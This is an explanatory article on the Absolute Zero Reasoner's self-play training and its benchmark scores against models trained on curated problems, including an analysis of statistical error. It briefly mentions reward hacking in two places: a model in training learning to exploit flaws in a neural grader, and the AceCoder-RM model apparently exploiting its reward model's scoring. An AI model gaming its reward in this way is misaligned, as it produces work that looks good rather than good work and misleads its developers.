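# Absolute Zero Reasoner's benchmark results against models trained on human-curated data

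## What is the Absolute Zero Reasoner, and in what sense does it use no data?

The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) is a method for training a large language model to reason. The model writes its own small practice exercises about Python programs and tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks its answers. Researchers at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and Pennsylvania State University developed the method and also use its name for the models it produces.

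Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, described AZR and reported that one of their models scored slightly higher on average on coding and mathematics benchmarks than earlier models trained on thousands of problems people had prepared. They posted the paper online in May 2025 and revised it in October. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, published it in its 2025 proceedings, and the method drew wide press attention in January 2026. The paper's subtitle is "Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data", but whether "zero" is accurate depends on which stage of a model's training one starts counting from.

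### How language models usually learn to reason

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust a model until it is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text and code, most of it written by people. A pretrained model can already write short programs and do some mathematics, though unreliably. Every AZR experiment starts from a pretrained model. The two main ones are versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The Base version had general pretraining, and the Coder version had extra pretraining on code.

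One way to continue from there is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Developers collect problems with their answers and the reasoning behind each answer, and train the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning comes from human experts or from a stronger AI model. Zhao and colleagues argue that expert labelling does not scale well, and that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to copy from.

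In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers supply problems and their correct answers, but no worked solutions. The model writes its own reasoning, and a program rewards it if its final answer matches the correct one. Training then makes responses like those that earned a reward more likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can use any reasoning to reach it.

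Many developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions before applying RLVR. In the zero setting, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its R1 work in early 2025, they skip the fine-tuning and apply RLVR directly to the pretrained model. The "zero" refers only to worked solutions. Developers still need curated data, meaning problems with answers or tests that people wrote, collected or filtered. The models that Zhao and colleagues chose for comparison had trained on about 2,000 to 484,000 such problems. AZR does without these as well, which is why its name adds "absolute".

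### One round of training

In AZR, a single model sets problems as the proposer and answers them as the solver. Both roles share the same parameters, so what the model learns in one role also changes how it behaves in the other.

Before training starts, the model needs a small stock of problems. The team gave it one program, the identity function, which returns whatever goes in. Starting from that example, the untrained model generated more programs until the stock held four batches' worth. Zhao and colleagues note that the model can start without any example, and that they chose the simplest program they could.

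Each round then begins with the proposer. Its prompt contains six earlier problems from the stock and an instruction to write something different. The model replies with a new program and an input for it.

Python runs the program on that input and records the output. The program must pass three checks to count as a valid problem. It must run without an error and return something. It must avoid a list of forbidden modules, including those for random numbers, dates and system access. And it must give the same output when run a second time, because a program whose output varies has no single correct answer. A program that passes goes into the stock along with its input and output.

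This step removes the need for an outside answer key. Running the program produces the answer, so the model does not have to know the answer to its own problem. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with earlier self-play methods in which a second neural network grades the answers. A model in training can learn to exploit flaws in such a grader, which is much harder to do with an interpreter that executes code.

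The solver now works on the new problems. If the proposer has produced too few valid ones to fill the batch, older problems from the stock fill the rest. Python checks the solver's answers, both roles receive their rewards, and the training algorithm updates the model. The team's standard configuration is set to 500 of these steps.

### Three types of problem

Every problem has three parts: a program, an input and an output. AZR hides one of them and asks the solver for it. Suppose the proposer writes this function, which adds up the odd numbers in a list:

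```python
def f(numbers):
    return sum(n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1)
```

With the input [1, 2, 5], Python returns 6.

In the first type of problem, which Zhao and colleagues call deduction, the solver has to predict the output. Given the function and the list [1, 2, 5], the correct answer is 6. To find it, the model has to trace the program step by step.

In abduction, the solver is given the function and the output, 6, and has to find a list that produces it. The original list works, but so does [3, 3], so Python runs the function on the solver's list and accepts it if the output matches. In one training example from the paper, the program searched a list for neighbouring numbers that add up to a target. The solver tried one input after another, tracing the code by hand each time, until it found one that gave the required output. This input differed from the proposer's but still counted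 as correct.

In induction, the solver writes the program. The proposer takes an existing function from the stock and writes ten inputs for it, plus a short message about what the function does, and Python computes the ten outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, which for the function above might include [4] with output 0 and [7, 8] with output 7. It must write a function that also gives the right results on the five pairs it has not seen. Without hidden pairs, the solver could pass by listing the known answers. The message is included because infinitely many functions fit any five examples.

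These tasks are not mathematics in the ordinary sense, and they are not quite the same as coding benchmark problems, although induction is fairly close. Zhao and colleagues chose code because a programming language can express any computation, and because earlier research had found that training on code improves reasoning more generally. Any improvement on mathematics questions has to carry over from practice with programs.

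### How the rewards work

The proposer's reward depends on how hard its problem is for the solver. The model attempts the problem eight times as solver, and the share of correct attempts is the success rate. If the solver always or never succeeds, the proposer gets 0. Otherwise, it gets one minus the success rate. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, the success rate is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75.

The reasoning is that a model learns little from a problem it always gets right or always gets wrong. The rule gives the largest rewards for the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty. The proposer receives 0.875 if the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, 0.5 if it succeeds four times, 0.125 if it succeeds seven times and nothing if it never succeeds. If the solver has a one-in-twenty chance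 of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all eight about two times in three, and the proposer will then receive nothing for a solvable problem.

The solver's reward is simpler, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Python compares answers by value, so two sets with the same members in a different order count as equal. During training, a wrong answer in the right format scores −0.5 instead of 0, and a response with a broken format scores −1. For the proposer, a program that fails Python's checks also counts as a broken format.

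These numbers are not directly comparable. A proposer reward of 0.75 may be excellent or ordinary, depending on what the other proposals earned. The training algorithm, which Zhao and colleagues named Task-Relative REINFORCE++, therefore sorts responses into six groups, one for each combination of role and problem type. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If proposals of one type average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a reward of 0.75 becomes +1. The update makes responses above their group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

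The two roles partly compete. Zhao and colleagues observed that when one role's rewards rose, the other's often fell, as one would expect when the proposer gets higher rewards for problems that the solver mostly fails. The proposer gets zero reward for unsolvable problems, which keeps it from simply writing impossible ones.

### What "zero data" means

The easiest way to judge the claim is to compare the external inputs each method uses after pretraining. The third row of the table covers Genius, EMPO and TTRL, which date from about the same time as AZR and use human-written questions but no answers.

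| Method | Problems from outside | Answers from outside | Worked solutions from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLVR in the zero setting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning without answers (Genius, EMPO, TTRL) | Yes | No | No |
| AZR | No | No | No |

AZR uses no data in the sense that, after pretraining, it uses no collection of problems, answers or worked solutions from people or another AI model, apart from one trivial starting program. The wording of the claim has become a little more careful. In the May 2025 abstract, the model learns "without relying on any external data". In the NeurIPS version of *Absolute Zero*, the same sentence ends with "any external human or distillation data", where distillation means training on another model's outputs. The later wording is better, although that abstract also keeps the broader statement that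 AZR trains "entirely without external data".

The largest thing the "no data" label leaves out is pretraining. People did not write AZR's practice problems, but the starting models had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. The training loop depends on that knowledge, because a model that had never seen Python would have almost no chance of writing a valid program to run and check.

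People also wrote the prompts. The proposer's instructions call for code that "demands deep algorithmic reasoning" and describe the exercise as an I.Q. test for whoever has to solve it. The programs must keep track of changing values over many steps and finish within ten seconds. The instructions also suggest data structures (trees, heaps, stacks, queues and graphs) and techniques (recursion, dynamic programming, divide and conquer, and backtracking). This guidance resembles a short syllabus, though it is very different from a set of several thousand problems with answers.

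People also designed the rest of the system. The team chose the three problem types, the validity checks and both reward formulas, and took the response layout from DeepSeek's R1. It also used test results to decide what to keep. For example, it tried a fourth problem type, predicting the error message of a faulty program, but dropped it because it made no noticeable difference to later performance and took extra computing. Human-written benchmarks therefore had some influence on the method, though AZR never trained on their questions.

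Zhao and colleagues compare their approach to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered Go by playing against itself. AZR also learns by self-play, but it starts with a model that can already program, whereas AlphaZero started with random parameters and the rules of the game.

Other researchers have since used the phrase "zero data", though not always in the same sense. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a framework that, like AZR, generates its own material for training a language model to reason. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) uses it much more strictly. Its two models start from random parameters, whereas AZR starts from a model already trained on human text. One model proposes programs for a universal Turing machine, a minimal computer that can carry out any computation, and the other learns to predict the byte sequences those programs produce.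 Neither trains on any natural data, yet the second became predictably better at predicting several natural datasets as computing increased. This is an early proof of concept, and it tested how well the model predicts data, not whether it can solve coding or mathematics problems.

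## What do the benchmarks test, and how much does one question count?

Zhao and colleagues judged AZR mainly on nine public benchmarks, three for coding and six for mathematics. Each benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers or tests, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. The nine sets hold about 2,970 questions, with between 30 and 880 in each. The team averages the scores without weighting them by size, so a question in a small set counts for much more than one in a large set.

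### The coding benchmarks

HumanEval+ has 164 tasks. In each, the model is given the first line of a Python function and a short description, and has to write the rest. One task is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The tasks come from an older benchmark, HumanEval, which had fewer than ten tests per task on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed that wrong programs could pass those tests. ChatGPT's function for the common-elements task sorted the list and then turned it into a set, which does not keep the order, yet it passed every original test. HumanEval+ has an average of 764 tests per task. Success rates fell when 26 models were scored with these tests, and the largest drop was between 19% and 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had.

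MBPP+ does the same for MBPP, a set of short beginners' exercises on lists, strings and arithmetic. Each original exercise has a one- or two-line description and three tests, according to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). MBPP+ first had 399 tasks. In April 2024 the EvalPlus team, which maintains both "plus" benchmarks, removed 21 tasks whose original tests were wrong, leaving 378. The team also improved the checks, and expected these changes alone to raise scores by about 4 points. AZR's published results fit the newer set. Its 7B Coder model scored 69.6%, which is 263 out of 378, and no whole number out of 399 gives that percentage.

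LiveCodeBench is harder. Its problems come from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The model reads a description with a few example inputs and outputs, and must write a program that passes hidden tests, about 17 per problem. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the contests' hardest problems, because problems that nearly every model fails don't help compare models. The paper describes 511 problems, but the benchmark keeps growing, and the fifth release has 880, from May 2023 to January 2025, according to NVIDIA documentation. Zhao and colleagues used versions 1 to 5, which cover that whole period.

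### The mathematics benchmarks

The smallest sets come from American high-school contests. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, helps select students for the national olympiad. It has two 15-question exams each year, and AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 each combine both into 30 questions, as *MAS-OPD* (2026) explains. A typical question takes several steps of school-level algebra, geometry or counting, and the answer is a single number. AMC 2023 has 40 questions from an easier contest in the same series. An 83-question version also exists, but every AMC score that Zhao and colleagues report is a multiple of 2.5%, which is one question out of 40.

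MATH500 has 500 problems from a larger collection called MATH. They cover seven school subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five difficulty levels, from introductory contest questions to AIME standard. According to *When2Think* (2026), researchers drew the 500 at random and set them aside for testing after other MATH problems had gone into a widely used training set.

A model needs some science as well as mathematics to do well on the Minerva benchmark. Its 272 questions come from undergraduate courses on MIT's OpenCourseWare site, and *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) lists differential equations, solid-state chemistry and special relativity among the topics.

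OlympiadBench contains 8,476 mathematics and physics problems in English and Chinese, many with diagrams. Model developers usually test only on the English mathematics problems that have no images and need a definite answer, not a proof. He, Luo and colleagues give an example in *OlympiadBench* (2024). A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 on its faces. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. What is the chance that the second roll is a 2? The first roll is odd one time in three, and two of the six faces then show a 2. Otherwise, one face does. The answer is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6, or 2/9. GPT-4V, the strongest model in their tests, mistook 6 for an odd number and answered 1/4.

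*UnifiedPlayers* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, lists 675 questions in this English subset, while Hugging Face's *OlympiadBench* page lists 674. AZR's scores are consistent with 675 questions. The difference hardly matters, since one question in a set this large has almost no effect on the averages.

### Why the authors call these benchmarks out-of-distribution

A test is out-of-distribution when its questions differ in kind from the training problems. Zhao and colleagues apply the term to all nine benchmarks because AZR trains only on coding tasks it generates itself.

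They also ran three in-distribution tests, which are much more like the problems AZR practises on. CRUXEval consists of 800 short Python functions, each with an input and an output. In CRUXEval-I the model has to find an input, as in AZR's abduction problems, and in CRUXEval-O it has to find the output, as in deduction. *CRUXEval* (2024) also resembles AZR's practice in using a language model, Code Llama 34B, to write the functions. LiveCodeBench-Execution, a separate part of LiveCodeBench, is another output-prediction test. None of the three tests counts towards AZR's averages.

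The nine out-of-distribution benchmarks differ in how similar they are to AZR's training tasks. HumanEval+ tasks are fairly close to AZR's induction problems, while a question on solid-state chemistry is very different. "Out-of-distribution" also refers only to AZR's own training, and some of the benchmark questions may already have been in the starting models' pretraining data.

### From answers to averages

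A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most chatbots pick at random among the likelier tokens, so the same question can get different answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model gives the same answer each time, at least on the same hardware and software. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding for AZR and all the models they compared it with, so that others could reproduce the scores.

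When only one answer per question is scored, a model that would solve an AIME question in six out of ten random attempts gets either full credit or none. Many researchers now average repeated attempts on the small sets instead. *UnifiedPlayers*, for example, averages 32 answers per question on AIME and AMC, but takes a single answer on MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

The coding average is the mean of the three coding scores, and the maths average is the mean of the six mathematics scores. The overall average is the mean of those two averages. To see what one AIME question is worth, start with its effect on the AIME score, which is 1/30, or 3.33 points. Dividing by six gives 0.56 points on the maths average, and halving that gives 0.28 points on the overall average. The same calculation works for every benchmark:

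| Benchmark | Questions | Effect of one question on the coding or maths average (points) | Effect on the overall average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| LiveCodeBench (versions 1 to 5) | 880 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
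| Minerva | 272 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

One AIME question counts as much as 22 or 23 OlympiadBench questions. The 100 AIME and AMC questions make up about 3% of all the benchmark questions but account for half of the maths average and a quarter of the overall average. A model that gets four more AIME questions right gains 1.1 points overall if its other results stay the same.

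### How large is the sampling error?

Any benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have chosen. With 30 different AIME questions of the same difficulty, a model would probably get a different score, even under greedy decoding. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the binomial formula estimates the standard error of its score as the square root of p(1 − p)/n. About two times in three, the score will fall within one standard error of what the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

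AZR's 7B Coder model solved 6 of the 30 questions on AIME 2024. The standard error of that score is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8/30, or 7.3 points. The standard error is 5.5 points on AIME 2025 and 7.8 on AMC 2023, but only 1.9 to 2.9 on the three larger mathematics sets. On the coding benchmarks, it is 2.9 points for HumanEval+, 2.4 for MBPP+ and 1.6 for LiveCodeBench.

Errors on separate benchmarks partly cancel when their scores are averaged. To find the standard error of the average, one squares each benchmark's standard error, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of benchmarks. This gives 1.35 points for the coding average and 2.1 for the maths average. Combining those two in the same way gives 1.25 points for the overall average, so a 95% range is about 2.5 points either side of the reported score. Nearly two thirds of the variance (the square of the standard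 error) comes from the 100 AIME and AMC questions.

The gap between two models' scores includes error from both. If the two scores had independent standard errors of 1.25 points each, the standard error of the gap would be 1.25 times the square root of two, or about 1.8 points, the same size as AZR's reported lead over the best earlier model. Two equally good models would show a gap of at least one standard error about 32% of the time by chance. Wang gives this figure in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) and calls such evidence very weak. If the errors were independent, a lead would have to reach about 3.5 points to pass the conventional 5% threshold.

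This assumption probably overstates the uncertainty, because the models answer the same questions. If a test contains unusually hard questions, both scores fall, and much of the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose two models each solve 20 of the 40 AMC questions. If their successes were unrelated, their results would differ on about 20 questions, and the standard error of the gap would be 11 points. If their results differ on only 10, the standard error falls to 8 points, because questions that both models solve or both miss don't contribute to the gap.

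The more strongly the models' results correlate, the more this helps AZR's comparison. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the overall gap would fall from 1.8 to 1.25 points. The published table gives only percentages, so readers can't calculate the correlation from it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends that developers publish this kind of information, including the differences between pairs of models and the standard errors of those differences.

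### What changes when researchers rerun the tests

The binomial estimate covers only the choice of questions, but a model's score also depends on how researchers run it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by running nine reasoning models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH500. Only the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the model randomly picks, changed between runs. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023.

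The same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters, even after the team averaged over several seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, moved scores by up to 15 points. Greedy decoding removes the effect of the seed, but not of the hardware or the prompt. It is also equivalent to a temperature of zero, and these models scored best at higher temperatures.

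Averaging over repeated runs reduces seed noise, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averages 32 answers per question and reports a standard deviation between seeds of only about 1 point on AIME 2024. But AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, a limitation that more runs don't fix.

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models that developers had trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math and found statistically significant improvements over the starting models, especially on the three larger sets, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Most reinforcement-learning methods brought no significant improvement to a smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on worked solutions.

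Their retests included three of the models that Zhao and colleagues compare with AZR, all trained on curated mathematics problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero's maths average across the six retested scores is 43.0, against 41.6 in the AZR paper. This raises its overall average by 0.7 points, more than a third of the lead that AZR's best 7B model has over it. The retested maths averages for SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero are each slightly less than 1 point below the AZR paper's figures. Scores on individual benchmarks changed much more. Oat-Zero scored 16.7% on AIME 2025 in the AZR paper but averaged 8.8% over ten runs in the retest. The two teams used different prompts, settings and numbers of runs, so the differences could also have causes other than seed noise.

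## How did AZR score against models trained on human-curated problems?

Zhao and colleagues compared two AZR models with ten models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on curated data. All twelve have about 7 billion parameters and started from a version of Qwen2.5. AZR-Coder, which started from the Coder version, had the highest average overall (50.4) and in coding (61.6), but came fourth in mathematics. AZR-Base, which started from the Base version, came sixth overall.

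### What did the rivals train on?

The ten comparison models come from six projects. *Absolute Zero* describes their training examples as "human-curated" in its abstract and "expert-labeled" in the caption of its first figure. Those descriptions fit some of the projects much better than others.

Four of the ten models are AceCoder models, and an AI model wrote the final version of all their training problems. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, started with about 124,000 questions and programs from three existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each question in the style of a LeetCode problem and wrote about 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so the team had a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write a program for each question and discarded every test that the program failed. They then dropped questions with fewer than five remaining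 tests, which left about 87,000. The AceCoder models trained on roughly the hardest quarter of these, or 22,000. Engineers designed this process, but no human expert labelled the answers.

The four AceCoder models differ in their starting model and their reward. In the "Rule" versions, a program gets a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. In the "RM" versions, the program is scored by a second neural network, which Zeng and colleagues trained on about 300,000 pairs of better and worse programs. Of the two models that started from the Coder version, the Rule model did better at coding. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the RM model had learned to exploit flaws in the second network's scoring.

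CodeR1's problems fit the "human-curated" label much better, because people wrote them for contests and practice sites. One CodeR1 model trained on 2,000 LeetCode problems. The other trained on those and 10,000 more, filtered by the developers from 26,000 in a collection called TACO, according to the project's page, *code-r1*. Zeng and colleagues say TACO's problems come from popular coding-contest sites. LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks, also draws on contest sites, so CodeR1 practised on the type of problem that benchmark uses.

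SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero each trained on 8,500 human-written problems, with answers, from the MATH dataset. One of the tests, MATH500, is drawn from the same dataset, so both models had practiced on very similar problems.

Engineers assembled the two largest training sets. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on 57,000 problems, which Zhao and colleagues describe only as "STEM + math samples". PRIME-Zero trained on 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 coding problems. The paper doesn't say how many problems in either set were written by people.

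PRIME-Zero also has a different reward system. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) introduced the method, in which a second model scores the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. This model learns from which final answers are correct, so nobody has to label individual steps. The main results table in *Absolute Zero* lists PRIME-Zero's starting model as Coder, but the appendix lists it as Math, the Qwen2.5 version with extra mathematics pretraining. The model's own page, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero*, confirms the appendix's version.

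AZR trained on none of these collections, but it trained at least as much as the models that did. With the standard settings, the solver works on 192 problems at each step, or 96,000 over a full run of 500 steps, including some repeats. Zhao and colleagues note that their models trained for more steps than is typical in the zero setting. For example, AceCoder's models that started from the Coder version trained for only 80 steps. Zhao and colleagues argue that longer training is less risky for AZR because a model that keeps getting new problems is less likely to overfit than one that sees a fixed set repeatedly.

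### The scores

The table below ranks the models by overall average. Instruct is the version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Starting model | Problems from outside | Coding average | Maths average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1-LC2k | Instruct | 2,000 | 60.5 | 35.6 | 48.0 |
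| AceCoder-RM | Instruct | 22,000 | 58.3 | 37.4 | 47.9 |
| CodeR1-12k | Instruct | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| AZR-Base | Base | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Base | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Instruct | 22,000 | 55.4 | 36.9 | 46.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Math | 8,500 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| AceCoder-RM | Coder | 22,000 | 57.3 | 27.5 | 42.4 |
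| PRIME-Zero | Math | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

The next table gives the same models' scores on each benchmark, with the mathematics sets running from largest to smallest.

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | Minerva | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AZR-Coder | 83.5 | 69.6 | 31.7 | 38.2 | 72.6 | 36.4 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
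| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 80.5 | 64.3 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 81.8 | 32.7 | 60.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| CodeR1-LC2k | 81.7 | 71.7 | 28.1 | 36.7 | 75.0 | 33.5 | 45.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| AceCoder-RM (Instruct) | 79.9 | 71.4 | 23.6 | 36.7 | 76.4 | 34.6 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| CodeR1-12k | 81.1 | 73.5 | 29.3 | 36.9 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 37.5 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| AZR-Base | 71.3 | 69.1 | 25.3 | 38.5 | 74.4 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
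| SimpleRL-Zoo | 73.2 | 63.2 | 25.6 | 41.0 | 77.0 | 35.7 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| AceCoder-Rule (Instruct) | 77.4 | 69.0 | 19.9 | 37.8 | 76.0 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Oat-Zero | 62.2 | 59.0 | 15.2 | 41.6 | 80.0 | 34.9 | 62.5 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| AceCoder-Rule (Coder) | 80.5 | 70.4 | 29.0 | 27.4 | 62.8 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| AceCoder-RM (Coder) | 78.0 | 66.4 | 27.5 | 29.0 | 62.6 | 29.4 | 27.5 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
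| PRIME-Zero | 49.4 | 51.1 | 11.0 | 41.8 | 81.2 | 37.9 | 67.5 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

Zhao and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, but these scores stayed the same.

Models trained on more problems did not reliably have higher overall averages. PRIME-Zero was trained on the most problems and had the lowest average, and CodeR1 scored slightly higher overall with 2,000 problems than with 12,000.

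### Are AZR-Coder's two leads larger than chance?

AZR-Coder's overall average is 1.8 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero's. This gap is 1.0 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent and 1.4 if their correlation is 0.5, both below the usual threshold of about two for statistical significance. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested Open-Reasoner-Zero and found a higher maths average, which would reduce AZR-Coder's lead to about 1.1 points.

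The small overall lead combines a large advantage in coding with a smaller deficit in mathematics. AZR-Coder's coding average is 6.0 points higher than Open-Reasoner-Zero's, which is about three standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Much of the coding lead comes from LiveCodeBench, where AZR-Coder scored 31.7% and Open-Reasoner-Zero 22.0%, a difference that adds 1.6 points to the overall gap. The 2.5-point deficit in mathematics reduces the overall gap by 1.25 points.

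The 0.3-point coding lead over CodeR1-12k is much weaker, because its standard error is about 1.9 points, or 1.4 if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless present it as even more striking than the overall lead, because AZR had no curated coding problems to learn from. The percentages imply that AZR-Coder solved 4 more HumanEval+ tasks than CodeR1-12k and about 21 more LiveCodeBench problems, but 15 fewer MBPP+ tasks. If it had failed two more HumanEval+ tasks, CodeR1-12k would have had the higher average.

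It is more accurate to call AZR-Coder and CodeR1 tied, as the result doesn't show that AZR-Coder is better at coding. A tie is still a good result for AZR, since CodeR1 was trained on thousands of human-written contest problems and AZR was trained on none.

Differences in test set-up can also change scores by much more than 0.3 points. Zeng and colleagues tested their own AceCoder models on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and version 4 of LiveCodeBench, and their averages differ from those in the AZR paper by 1.1 to 3.2 points. The two models that started from Instruct did better in Zeng and colleagues' tests, and the two that started from Coder did worse. Some of this must come from the different LiveCodeBench versions. The best of the four averages 59.6 in these tests, which is not enough to overtake AZR-Coder.

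The scores differ far more for the Coder starting model, before any reinforcement learning. It scored 53.0% on HumanEval+ in Zeng and colleagues' tests and 80.5% in the AZR paper. Both teams used the same questions, so the difference probably comes from the prompts or from how each team extracted the program from the model's reply. Models without instruction tuning are especially sensitive to such details.

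### What the headline results leave out

*Absolute Zero* says in its abstract that AZR achieves the best overall performance "on coding and mathematical reasoning tasks", but its introduction describes AZR's mathematics results only as "competitive". Someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that AZR leads in both subjects.

Three models trained on human-curated problems have higher maths averages than AZR-Coder, which scores 39.1. PRIME-Zero is ahead by 6.7 points, Oat-Zero by 5.2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero by 2.5. SimpleRL-Zoo, the only other curated-data model trained on mathematics, is 0.6 points behind AZR-Coder. If the errors are independent, only PRIME-Zero's lead is significant at the 5% level. It is about 2.2 standard errors, compared with about 1.7 for Oat-Zero and 0.8 for Open-Reasoner-Zero. The averages are very noisy because AIME and AMC together have only 100 questions.

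Open-Reasoner-Zero solved 46 more questions than AZR-Coder on each of the larger mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Those gaps are about 3.5 and 2.5 standard errors respectively, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, though Open-Reasoner-Zero's lead on the maths average could be. All four maths-trained models beat AZR-Coder on both benchmarks.

On MATH500, AZR-Coder came tenth out of twelve, with a score of 72.6%. Even the four code-trained models that started from Instruct did better, scoring between 74.0% and 76.4%. Instruct was already better at math than Coder before this training, so the ranking partly reflects the starting models.

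AZR did better on Minerva, the set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions. AZR-Base scored 38.2%, the highest of all twelve models, but beat PRIME-Zero by only one question. AZR-Coder came fourth, ahead of three of the four maths-trained models.

AZR-Base also scores much lower on coding than AZR-Coder. Its coding average of 55.2 is below those of all six code-trained models, and slightly below that of Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained on mathematics and other STEM problems. It trails AceCoder-Rule (Instruct) by only 0.2 points, but CodeR1-12k by 6.1 points, or about three standard errors. Only AZR-Coder's results therefore support the claim that AZR matches or beats models trained on curated coding problems.

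### How can a model lead overall without leading in maths?

The overall average gives coding and maths equal weight, so a model that is good at both can beat one that is excellent at one and poor at the other. PRIME-Zero, the most extreme case, has the best maths average, 45.8, and the worst coding average, 37.2. It scores 6.7 points higher than AZR-Coder in maths but 24.4 points lower in coding, which leaves it 8.9 points behind overall.

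Developers trained most of the competing models for either maths or coding, so these models had little chance to do well in both. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the code-trained models' maths averages were only 0.65 points higher, on average, than those of their starting models, and that the maths-trained models gained an average of 2.0 points in coding.

The average gain of 2.0 points covers SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, but not PRIME-Zero. Leaving out PRIME-Zero is somewhat justified because it trained on both math and coding problems. But about 94% of those problems were math, and its coding average fell from the Math starting model's 45.0 to 37.2. Including it would turn the average gain into a loss of 0.4 points. PRIME-Zero's result also suggests that training on both subjects is not enough to ensure a balanced model.

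AZR trains only on programs, so by subject it belongs with the code-trained models. AZR-Coder matches the best of these six models at coding and scores higher than all of them in mathematics, where the closest, AceCoder-RM (Instruct), averages 37.4.

AZR-Coder comes first under three reasonable ways of weighting the results, but never by a margin that clearly exceeds the sampling error. If mathematics and coding count equally, it leads by 1.8 points. If each of the nine benchmarks counts equally, mathematics makes up two thirds of the total and the lead shrinks to 0.4 points. Open-Reasoner-Zero would overtake AZR-Coder if mathematics counted for more than about 71%. If every question counts equally, AZR-Coder has about 1,431 correct answers out of 2,969, against about 1,405 for CodeR1-12k and 1,404 for Open-Reasoner-Zero, a lead of 0.9 points.

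## Does AZR still lead when the models start from the same base?

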